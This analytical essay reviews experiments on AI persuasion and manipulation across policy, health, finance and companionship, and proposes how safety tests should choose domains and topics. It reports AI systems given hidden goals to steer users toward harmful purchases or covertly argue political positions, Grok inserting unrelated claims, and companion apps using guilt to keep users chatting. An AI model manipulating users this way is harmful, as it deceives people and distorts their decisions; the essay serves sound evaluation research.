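Participants couldn't have prior knowledge of a fund or supplement that the researchers had just invented. They could still use general knowledge, such as the fact that a fund with higher returns usually carries more risk. But they couldn't rely on experience with the product itself, as they could with a sleeping tablet they had taken for years or a fund in which they had lost money. No party or church had a position on either product, so participants had little need to defend a view of it to protect their identity.

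Policy was the only domain with real topics, so it was the only one where people could have already heard the arguments or known their party's view. Yet the AI's advantage was larger on policy than on health, which is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge and identity strongly protect people from AI. The evidence is weak because the differences in baselines and conversation quality could have hidden such an effect.

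Participants also couldn't leave their browser window during the study. The researchers imposed this rule so that people wouldn't discover the campaign groups were fictional, but it kept them from checking anything else too. A real customer could look up a fund's past performance or ask a pharmacist about a supplement. Participants were offered an adviser only after they had given their final opinion, so the offer couldn't affect the measured change in belief.

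After the conversation, participants answered questions about their financial literacy, attitudes to risk, interest in their health and attitudes to AI. The paper doesn't report whether people with better financial knowledge were harder to persuade, though it might be possible to check this with the data. The conversation may also have influenced some of the answers.

All the finance results came from choices between a stable and a risky fund, and all the health results came from choices between two supplements. People might respond very differently to advice about a pension, a mortgage, a vaccine or an operation. Effects can vary greatly between political topics, so a single type of decision is weak evidence about finance or health as a whole.

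### Bad purchases and bad coping strategies

A smaller experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared financial decisions with emotional ones. Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical problems with GPT-4o. Each financial scenario was about choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a clothes shop, and each emotional one was about dealing with low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend or criticism at work.

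Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the person's budget, and one with high subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoiding the problem, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

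Some participants talked to a neutral version of the AI, which aimed to help them. Others talked to a manipulative version with a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. The table shows how often people made a harmful shift, either from the good option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another.

| Measure | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | 28.3% | 12.8% |
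| Manipulative AI | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Difference | 33.1 points | 29.5 points |
| Odds ratio | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The manipulative AI had a larger effect on financial decisions in percentage points, but a larger effect on emotional decisions in odds ratios. Cohen's *h*, another measure of the difference between two percentages, was 0.68 for both. (The paper's abstract says that harmful shifts rose from 35.8% to 62.3% in the financial scenarios, but the figures in its detailed results match its effect sizes. With the abstract's figures, the effect on emotional decisions would be larger in percentage points too.)

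Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more vulnerable in the financial scenarios, where 49.4% of decisions across all the AI versions shifted in a harmful direction, compared with 32.2% in the emotional ones. But the gap between financial and emotional decisions was already 15.5 points with the neutral AI, and it was 19.1 points with the manipulative one. Manipulation added less than 4 points to the gap, and the study was far too small to distinguish that from chance.

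Across all versions of the AI, people also kept the good option more often in the emotional scenarios than in the financial ones (29.9% against 12.6%). The paper's text describes this result as people keeping harmful choices, and infers that manipulation in the emotional scenarios mainly reinforced harmful beliefs. Its detailed figures contradict this, since people kept harmful options at similar rates in both domains (20.2% for emotional decisions and 23.9% for financial ones).

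These effects are hard to compare in size with the DeepMind results because the studies used different baselines. Sabour and colleagues compared a manipulative AI with a helpful one, so their figures include both the harm from manipulation and the loss of helpful advice. Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI with cards that argued for the same side, so their figures exclude whatever effect the cards had. If both studies had used a baseline with no message, the first would probably have found smaller effects and the second larger ones.

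The experiment supports the finding that more manipulative techniques don't necessarily produce more manipulation. A third version of the AI had the same hidden goal plus a list of 11 strategies, such as flattery, urgency and guilt. It caused harmful shifts in 59.6% of financial decisions and 41.5% of emotional ones, almost the same as the version without the list. However, GPT-4o may have used many of these strategies without the list, and the paper counts strategies only for the version that had it.

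Participants rarely seemed to notice the hidden goal. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the manipulative version without the list called it helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 8.1% in the emotional scenarios. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

### Does one domain predict another?

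In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that success in one domain does not predict success in another. The paper makes the slightly more cautious claim that none of the three domains is "highly predictive of the others". But the study tested only one model, which is too few to support either claim.

The results show that the size of an effect in one domain can be a bad estimate of its size in another. The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs was 4.76 on finance but 1.04 on health, so someone who saw only the finance result would have badly overestimated the effect on health. How a model ranks against other models in one domain might still predict how it ranks in the rest, but testing this requires several models.

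Suppose one model beats the baseline by 30 points on finance, 18 on policy and 9 on health, and a second model beats it by 20, 12 and 6. The effects differ greatly between domains, but the second model's effect is always two-thirds of the first's. Given that pattern, a tester with all the first model's results would need only one of the second's to predict the other two exactly. Testing the first model alone couldn't show whether the pattern existed.

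The same models came first and last on both political issues that Chen and colleagues tested, which gives some reason to expect a consistent ranking, at least within politics. Models that are generally good at arguing may also be more persuasive on finance and health. Safeguards could change the ranking on health if one company restricts medical advice and another doesn't.

Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing each important domain separately, which is a sensible precaution until researchers have tested several models in the same domains. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a model is harmless on finance just because it had little effect on health, but they are much weaker evidence that people are harder to manipulate about their health than about their money.

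## Does it matter that some topics rarely come up with a chatbot?

Akbulut and colleagues paid people to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen, and most experiments on AI persuasion work in a similar way. Outside a study, a chatbot can change someone's mind about a subject only if the subject comes up. Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it applies here too:

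average effect = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose a chatbot can shift opinions on abortion by 10 points among users who discuss it, but only 2% do. The average shift across all users is 0.2 points. If it shifts opinions on diets by only 4 points but half its users discuss them, the average shift is 2 points, ten times as large. An experiment that assigned everyone a conversation about one of the two topics would instead find a larger shift on abortion.

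### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured persuasion in something close to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

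- *Covert persuasion* (1,422 people). For eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the point fitted naturally.
- *Open persuasion* (632 people). The chatbot had no such instruction, but in the final survey these participants had one conversation with an AI that plainly argued against their view on UBI.
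- *Comparison* (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instruction, and the conversation in the final survey was about autumn.

The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians seldom discuss it, it has some support in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

Covert persuasion still moved attitudes very little, by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07), compared with 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

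Velez and colleagues had expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the covert group, but after five weeks it had done so with only a third of them. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, only 60% of the covert group had encountered UBI by the end.

The covert group averaged about 65 conversations each, and the chatbot raised UBI in 3.4% of them. If those conversations had been spread at random, the chatbot would have raised UBI with nearly 90% of people. It reached far fewer, presumably because some participants talked about jobs and money much more often than others. So a topic's share of conversations can be a poor guide to the share of people a persuader could reach.

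### Rarity explains only part of the gap

The 40% who never encountered UBI can't account for a tenfold difference. Covert persuasion raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60 because some mentions of UBI didn't argue that side.) If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, its effect on them was:

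0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If everyone had been reached in the same way, the average effect would therefore have roughly doubled, but would still have been about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

| Type of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Covert, averaged over the whole group | 0.03 |
| Covert, among people who heard the argument | 0.07 |
| Covert, among people who heard it, if a natural opening arose in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
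| One open conversation | 0.36 |

Brevity probably explains much of the remaining gap. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. More frequent mentions didn't seem to help. Participants in the top third for openings in earlier conversations heard more than twice as many arguments as those in the bottom third, but their views changed no more.

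The tenfold gap may also exaggerate the difference in lasting influence, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had last heard about UBI days or weeks before. The estimate for people with a recent opening was twice as high, although they differed from the rest in what they chose to talk about. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, most of AI's effect had faded within five to ten months.

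An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction can work when people discuss the subject properly. Researchers paid participants to talk about social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or followed a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. The one-sided version made attitudes 0.17 standard deviations more favourable. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine. The instruction also allowed the chatbot to argue at greater length than it could about UBI, so the test can't show how much of the effect came from users' interest in the subject and how much from the chatbot's persistence.

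### Which topics offer an opening

Velez and colleagues found that participants rarely raised the most contentious political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%.

A chatbot with a hidden position on abortion would therefore have to wait a long time for the topic to come up, or change the subject. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. Even with the restrained version tested here, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the comparison group did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

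Arguments for UBI were also easier for the chatbot to work into a conversation than arguments against it. The chatbot reached 65% of the people it was meant to win over to UBI but only 56% of those it was meant to turn against it. This may have affected which side looked more resistant. In the open conversation, supporters of UBI moved further than opponents (0.42 compared with 0.22 standard deviations). Under covert persuasion, opponents seemed to move further (0.06 compared with 0.02), though both effects are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

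The covert effect did not vary with the strength of people's prior attitudes, measured as distance from the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence that strong attitudes offer no protection, because an effect of 0.034 is too small to vary much. The open conversation may have had less effect on people with stronger attitudes, but that result depended on the method of analysis.

The experiment tested only one topic and one covert method. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it argue at greater length, though users would then be more likely to notice. Persuasion was probably easier in the study than it would normally be, because the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, and because UBI is less divisive than most political issues. On the other hand, participants knew they were in a study and that they might encounter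 persuasive material.

### What people ask chatbots about

Data on ordinary use show which subjects people raise unprompted by researchers. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with Claude over one week. Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026) summarises a New York Times story about a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper.

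| Subject | Share of conversations | Chatbot | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life advice of any kind | About 15% | ChatGPT | Faisal |
| Relationships and other interpersonal problems (part of life advice) | About 7% | ChatGPT | Faisal |
| Health and medicine, as the main subject | 10.2% | ChatGPT | Rutgers University |
| Politics, government or law | 7.8% | ChatGPT | Rutgers University |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | Claude | Anthropic |
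| Elections or voting | 0.51% | Claude | Anthropic |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | Claude | Anthropic |

The categories overlap and the users differ, so small differences between rows mean little. OpenAI's published categories are too broad to fill the gaps. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that "practical guidance" made up 28.1% of consumer messages in September 2026, but that category combines health and fitness with tutoring, how-to advice and creative ideas. For money, the best figure here is the 4.5% from the UBI experiment, which also includes work and comes from people the researchers paid to chat.

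Few chatbot conversations are about public debate, although politics as a whole looks almost as common as health. In the Rutgers data, 53% of political conversations concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Another 43% concerned society at large, which amounts to only about 3% of all conversations. A broader count of health conversations that included emotional support reached 22%.

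### Do experiments overstate the risk?

People rarely discuss politics with chatbots, and several writers conclude that experiments therefore exaggerate what AI persuasion can do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. That saving is useful but modest, given that the AI conversation itself costs almost nothing.

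In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed in advance to pay attention. One campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about one in 300 to 600 targeted voters.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. Advertisements also differ from conversations, even when AI generates them, so their failure is weak evidence about how well conversations persuade.

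Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI's lead over professionals probably doesn't extend beyond the laboratory, but stresses that AI's persuasiveness is hard to measure. The researchers who tested 707 political issues in 2025 themselves warned that people might not choose to have long political discussions with an AI.

This argument is convincing for politics, and the UBI experiment is the best evidence for it. But it applies most strongly to a campaign that has to start the conversation. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, though they are usually asking about something other than politics.

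### When people ask for advice

That difficulty may be much smaller in health, money and relationships. Someone who asks a chatbot how to invest their savings has raised the subject, wants an answer and will probably read all of it. A biased chatbot could manipulate them through the advice itself, without having to slip in an aside about something else, as it did with UBI.

There is some evidence for this view, though most of it concerns whether chatbots have the opportunity to influence people, not whether they do. Nearly half of the people in the Rutgers panel had at least one conversation that touched on health, and people asked a question in 80% of health conversations. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, found that people increasingly treated chatbots as authorities on personal questions between 2023 and 2026, including by letting them make decisions. This was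 more common among younger users. The 52 people who donated their chat histories for analysis were often unaware of how much they did this.

The social media test comes closer to measuring influence. Its topic partly concerned health, and a hidden instruction changed people's attitudes when they discussed that topic directly. But the researchers had paid them to bring it up. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, nearly half of the chatbot users had followed a chatbot's health advice, although people would also follow good advice.

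Users also seem to check little of what a chatbot tells them during the conversation. In the Rutgers University data, users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and introduced an outside source in 0.36%. They may check more often when the topic is their health, or they may check outside the conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT as an adviser on subjects from finance to politics, but leaves open whether they trust it as much on health and money as on cooking.

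A domain that comes up often can still consist of topics that rarely do. Health is the main subject of one ChatGPT conversation in ten. But if one health conversation in a hundred concerned a particular supplement, the supplement would come up in only 0.1% of all conversations, less often than immigration did on the experimental platform. A company selling that supplement would have about as few openings as one promoting UBI. The shortage would largely disappear if the company had a broader aim, such as steering people towards paid treatments in general.

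Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. But people were much more likely to ask Claude for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Campaigns have also had more success with ballot measures than with general elections, so people who ask about these lower-profile contests may be among the easiest to persuade.

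## Which domains should a test of AI manipulation cover?

A company testing whether its model can manipulate people can't cover every subject they might raise, and the subjects it chooses can decide the result. A model may look harmless on abortion and dangerous on pensions because of what the audience knows, what the comparison group read or how the company trained the model. If the company tests only one of these subjects, it could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

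### What companies and the EU require

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google's *critical capability level* for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI counts.

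The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, and Google calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and misaligned AI, but not manipulation. A model that persuaded many people to make moderately bad decisions might therefore cross no threshold.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro mainly in domains where its internal experts thought severe harm was most likely, but it did not name those domains. Participants in its study could donate to a cause or sign a petition, which suggests that the topics were publicly debated. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. They checked whether the model would produce harmful text, but not whether the text would change anyone's mind. Google DeepMind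 concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, but results on causes and petitions are weak evidence about manipulation in personal finance or health.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses the model against the manipulation threshold and includes outside testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on cybersecurity and weapons, but none on manipulation.

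Other companies have treated the risk differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, among the dangerous capabilities xAI assesses. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but set no threshold, saying researchers did not yet understand the capability well enough.

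All four companies have nevertheless signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess their most capable models for harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition specifies targets and methods but not topics, so the companies again choose which domains to test.

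### Topics chosen because people could be moved

Researchers have often tested persuasion on topics where it was likely to work. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic compared how persuasive Claude models and human writers were on 28 topics, including online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They chose complex and emerging issues because people were less likely to have firm views on them.

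Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, tested whether larger AI models write more persuasive messages, using 24 models, ten American policy issues and 25,982 people. They used data from an earlier experiment to choose issues on which that experiment had measurably persuaded people and average opinion in both parties was moderate, so that it had room to move. They also mixed liberal with conservative positions and more polarised issues with less polarised ones.

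These choices make sense for comparing models, because every model would score zero on a topic where nobody changes their mind. But they make the results a poor guide to how persuadable people are in general, because they make people look easier to persuade and topics look more alike than they are. Suppose the true effects on all political topics average 6 points with a standard deviation of 3, and researchers keep only the half on which people move most. The effects on those topics will average 8.4 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.8.

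The effects varied considerably even among these selected issues. The average message moved opinion by 5.8 points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across issues (95% interval 1.2 to 4.4). Messages about affirmative action had relatively small effects, while messages about private healthcare for veterans had much larger ones. The standard deviation across models was only 1.0 point after adjusting for model size. If two companies tested their models on different issues from this set, the difference between their results would probably be due more to the issues than to the models.

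The domain labels were also debatable. Hackenburg and colleagues classified three of the ten issues as healthcare, including assisted suicide and whether people should have to work to receive Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A test of these issues could accurately be described as covering health, but it would not measure whether an AI model could talk a patient out of taking their medicine.

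### Five rules for choosing

A tester could look for the domain where people are easiest to persuade. A model that barely persuades anyone there should do even less elsewhere, so a single test would put an upper limit on its effect. But it is hard to know which domain is easiest. In DeepMind's comparison of three domains, the answer depended on whether one measured the improvement over the cards or the share of people who changed their minds. The limit also fails if safeguards restrict the model in the easiest domain but not in others.

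The opposite rule is to choose the most resistant domains, such as votes for well-known presidential candidates. A model that can change those opinions can probably change weaker ones, so success would be a strong warning. But we would learn little from a failure, because most models would fail, including some that could do serious damage on less familiar subjects.

Testing the domains where a changed mind does the most harm best fits the purpose of Google's threshold. But experts have to guess which domains those are, and they may favour dangers that have been in the news. The people whose errors would matter most may also be hard to recruit. The EU's code mentions high-stakes decision-makers, but few ministers or central bankers take part in paid online studies. Ethical limits are also tightest in these domains, because researchers can't risk causing the harm that makes them important.

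A company can use its own records to find the domains its customers ask about most. Testing these would cover what most customers encounter and correct the heavy emphasis on political controversies, which seldom come up in ordinary chatbot conversations. But choosing domains this way gives a recipe and a cancer treatment equal weight if people ask about them equally often.

Finally, a tester could draw topics at random from a list. Only random selection supports conclusions about untested topics, and it prevents a company from picking topics on which its model looks safe. The results still depend on the list, because chat records, a polling company's website and a medical encyclopedia would produce very different samples of "health" topics. Many of the topics drawn would also be trivial.

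An invented example shows how far the rules can diverge. It assumes that a model tries to manipulate everyone who raises the subject.

| Decision | Users who raise it | Share of those whom the AI moves | Cost per person moved | Cost per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday purchase | 40% | 25% | $10 | $1,000 |
| Pension transfer | 5% | 8% | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Stopping a prescribed medicine | 10% | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

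People are easiest to persuade about everyday purchases, which are the most common subject but account for the least harm. They are hardest to persuade to stop taking a medicine, which accounts for the most harm. So the maximum number of people a model can persuade does not set an upper limit on the harm it can do.

An experiment of ordinary size would probably miss the effect of an AI that persuades patients to stop taking their medicine. If 5% of patients would stop anyway and the AI raised this to 6%, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 500 in each group, they would probably find no effect and might wrongly report that people resist manipulation about their medicines.

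The best compromise is to choose domains and topics by different rules. Testers should choose domains by potential harm and by how much people use AI in them, because these are the reasons the result matters. Within each domain, they should draw most topics at random from a published list, so that the result applies to more than the examples they would have picked themselves. They could make harmful topics more likely to be drawn, then correct for this by giving those topics less weight in the average. A few fixed topics, some easy and some hard, would let testers compare one model with the next.

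### How many topics does a domain need?

Most comparisons of domains have used very few topics. To see the cost of this, suppose that the true effects of persuasion vary between topics within each domain with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points. That is close to the 2.3 points from the 2024 experiment and within the range of 2 to 5 suggested by the other political studies. Suppose also that researchers test k topics in each domain and measure the effect on each with a standard error of s. The smallest difference between two domain averages that would count as statistically significant is then:

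smallest difference = 1.96 × √[2 × (τ² + s²) / k]

With three topics per domain and a standard error of 2 points on each, two domains would have to differ by 1.96 × √(2 × 13 / 3), or about 5.8 points, for the test to tell them apart. If AI conversations move opinion by about 10 points on average, one domain would have to be over 50% more persuadable than the other.

The researchers could instead spread the same participants over 30 topics. Each topic would have a tenth as many people, so s² would rise from 4 to 40, and the estimate for any single topic would be very rough. But the average for the domain would be more accurate, and the smallest significant difference would fall to about 3.5 points.

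| Topics per domain | Smallest significant difference | True difference needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 12.7 points |
| 3 | 5.8 points | 8.2 points |
| 10 | 4.1 points | 5.9 points |
| 30 | 3.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |

The right-hand column is the better guide for planning, because if the true difference equals the smallest statistically significant difference, a study has only about an even chance of detecting it.

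Recruiting more people can't make up for a shortage of topics. With three topics per domain, the smallest significant difference would still be 4.8 points even with unlimited participants, because three topics may not represent the whole domain, however precisely their average is measured. A test with ten topics and the original number of participants could detect a smaller difference. Most of the benefit of adding topics comes from the first ten or so, which matters because researchers have to write a comparison text and check the ethics for each one.

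All this applies to conclusions about domains. If a company only wants to know whether people resist persuasion more on three particular vaccine questions than on three particular mortgage questions, variation between other topics is irrelevant, and 3.2 points would be enough. But it would be a mistake to report that study's result as a finding about health and finance.

The number of participants in this example is realistic. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views, a standard error of 2 points requires 200 people in the AI group and 200 in the comparison group for each of the three topics. That makes 1,200 people per domain, close to the average of about 1,100 per experiment in DeepMind's nine experiments.

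### A test that could explain the differences

To learn why people resist persuasion more in some domains than in others, researchers need topics within each domain that differ in how much people know about them and how closely they relate to group identity. Even an accurate ranking of domains wouldn't explain the differences in resistance. The table gives possible topics for an American sample.

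| | Policy | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, tied to identity | Limits on abortion | Childhood vaccines | Funds that avoid oil companies |
| Familiar, not tied to identity | Seasonal clock changes | Sleeping tablets | Fixed or variable mortgages |
| Unfamiliar, tied to identity | Closing a little-known agency that one party dislikes | A new vaccine for a rare disease | A digital currency from the central bank |
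| Unfamiliar, not tied to identity | Licences for selling hearing aids | Two tests of kidney function | Two kinds of annuity |

Before the test, researchers could survey a separate group of people to measure what the public knows about each topic and how strongly the parties disagree about it. They shouldn't rely on their own guesses to decide which of the four rows a topic belongs in. If a random draw left one row nearly empty, they could draw more topics to fill it.

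Suppose familiarity with a topic reduces the effect of persuasion by 6 points in every domain, and the domain has no effect of its own. If three-quarters of the health topics were familiar but only a quarter of the finance topics were, health would look 3 points more resistant than finance. The gap would disappear if both domains had the same share of familiar topics, which would show that the domain was not the cause.

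Familiar topics differ from unfamiliar ones in many ways besides how much people know about them, so researchers should change people's knowledge directly where possible. They could give a random half of participants a neutral briefing on the topic a week before the conversation, tell a random half where their party stands, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand did, and let a random half search the web or consult an adviser before giving their final answer. With 1,200 people in each of five domains, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 3 points from any one of these measures in the combined data. They would need a much larger study to find out whether advisers protect people better in health than in finance.

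The comparison groups need to be the same in every domain. Three would be useful:

- *An unrelated conversation* shows how far the AI moves people in total.
- *A human-written text* of fixed length and style, arguing for the same side, shows what the AI adds to older methods. This is closest to the baseline in Google's threshold.
- *An honest AI*, arguing for the same side with accurate claims and no pressure, shows what manipulation adds to ordinary persuasion.

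Suppose a manipulative AI shifts people's beliefs 10 points more than an unrelated conversation does in both health and finance, while an honest AI shifts them 9 points more in health and 4 in finance. The manipulative AI is equally persuasive in both domains, but manipulation adds 1 point in health and 6 in finance. A test of manipulation should detect this difference, which it can't do without the honest AI.

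Researchers should test the model with and without its safeguards, because models' willingness to persuade depends on the subject. According to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, leading models in August 2025 nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories when asked, but did so less often on clearly harmful subjects.

Refusals can change which of two domains looks more resistant to persuasion. If a model argues in only 40% of health conversations and moves people 10 points when it does, its average effect across all health conversations is 4 points. If it always argues about finance and moves people 6 points, people seem easier to manipulate on finance, even though the health arguments moved them more. Recording how often the model tries to persuade would reveal this.

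Measuring beliefs again after a few weeks is difficult in practice because researchers normally have to tell participants about any deception and correct false claims at the end of the session, which removes the effect they want to follow. They could delay the correction on harmless topics, such as the choice between two brands of notebook, if an ethics committee agreed. For serious topics, they could follow only the people who heard honest arguments. That would show how quickly opinions drift back in each domain, but not whether false beliefs last longer than true ones.

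A large company could afford to run this test with 30 topics per domain and groups of 600. Each domain would need four groups, one for each condition: an unrelated conversation, an honest AI, a manipulative AI with safeguards, and a manipulative AI without them. That makes 2,400 people per domain, or 12,000 for five domains. DeepMind's study was only slightly smaller, and King reports that the company has released all the materials other laboratories would need to repeat it.

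### Companionship, romance and mental health

Few experiments on AI persuasion cover the subjects on which people may be most vulnerable. Sabour and colleagues included low self-esteem and quarrels with friends, but their participants discussed hypothetical problems with an AI they had just started using. The results may not apply to someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for months.

The three protections discussed earlier may all be weak here. People can't look up whether their partner really loves them, and no doctor or adviser has heard both sides of the relationship. Identity might strengthen the AI's influence if a user sees their relationship with it as part of who they are. A companion that encourages someone to withdraw from friends also removes the people most likely to notice a problem. These are reasons to test the domain, but they don't show that people in it are easy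 to manipulate.

Most persuasion studies measure opinions, but a manipulative companion app might instead keep someone online, get them to pay for a subscription or make them feel unable to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss out on. In experiments, such replies made people chat up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. These tactics can work without changing anyone's opinion, so a test that measured only beliefs would miss their effect.

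Long studies are feasible. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and measured their loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers weren't trying to make anyone dependent, and an experiment that tried to could cause lasting harm. Excluding people with depression or a history of self-harm would reduce the danger, but it would also exclude the people the test is most meant to protect.

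Informed consent is another difficulty, because people who know that an AI will try to manipulate them may be on their guard. In one experiment, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum without the users' knowledge or consent. Some of the accounts posed as a trauma counsellor or a survivor of rape. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, there was an outcry, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

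King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to ethically test manipulation involving deeply held personal beliefs. Three approaches seem defensible. Researchers could let people form a bond with a companion over several weeks, and then have it promote something harmless, such as one of two equally good charities. They could examine conversations that users donate to see how often companions use manipulative techniques. Or they could work with an existing app to stop it from using guilt and pressure on a random half of its users. If those users then slept more, spent less or saw more of their friends than the other half, the difference would measure the harm of the tactics. The last two approaches would not expose anyone to more manipulation than before.

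The last approach is the most informative because it involves real attachments and consequences. But it requires a company to agree to a study that could show its product is harmful.

### Simulated people as a cheap screen

An AI model can play the person being persuaded, which costs almost nothing and puts nobody at risk. The most extensive example is a benchmark from October 2026, *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026). It has 1,000 fictional people with detailed life stories, five for each of 200 topics across nine domains. One AI model, DeepSeek, tried to persuade each of them using three methods, while DeepSeek, GPT-5 nano or Qwen played the person. With three repetitions, this produced 27,000 dialogues.

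That is more topics per domain than almost any human study has used, so the sampling problem largely disappears. But the order of the domains depended on which model played the person. The table shows success rates for the most effective method, in which the persuader estimated the person's view after each reply and adjusted its argument. Brackets show the rank among the nine domains, with 1 being the easiest.

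| Domain | DeepSeek | GPT-5 nano | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product safety | 44.6% (1) | 62.3% (1) | 10.1% (7) |
| Climate, environment and energy | 40.9% (4) | 42.4% (7) | 6.7% (9) |
| Health misinformation | 38.3% (5) | 38.8% (8) | 10.7% (4) |
| Digital security and AI | 32.4% (8) | 58.5% (3) | 10.9% (joint 2) |
| Politics, society and policy | 25.2% (9) | 33.0% (9) | 7.9% (8) |

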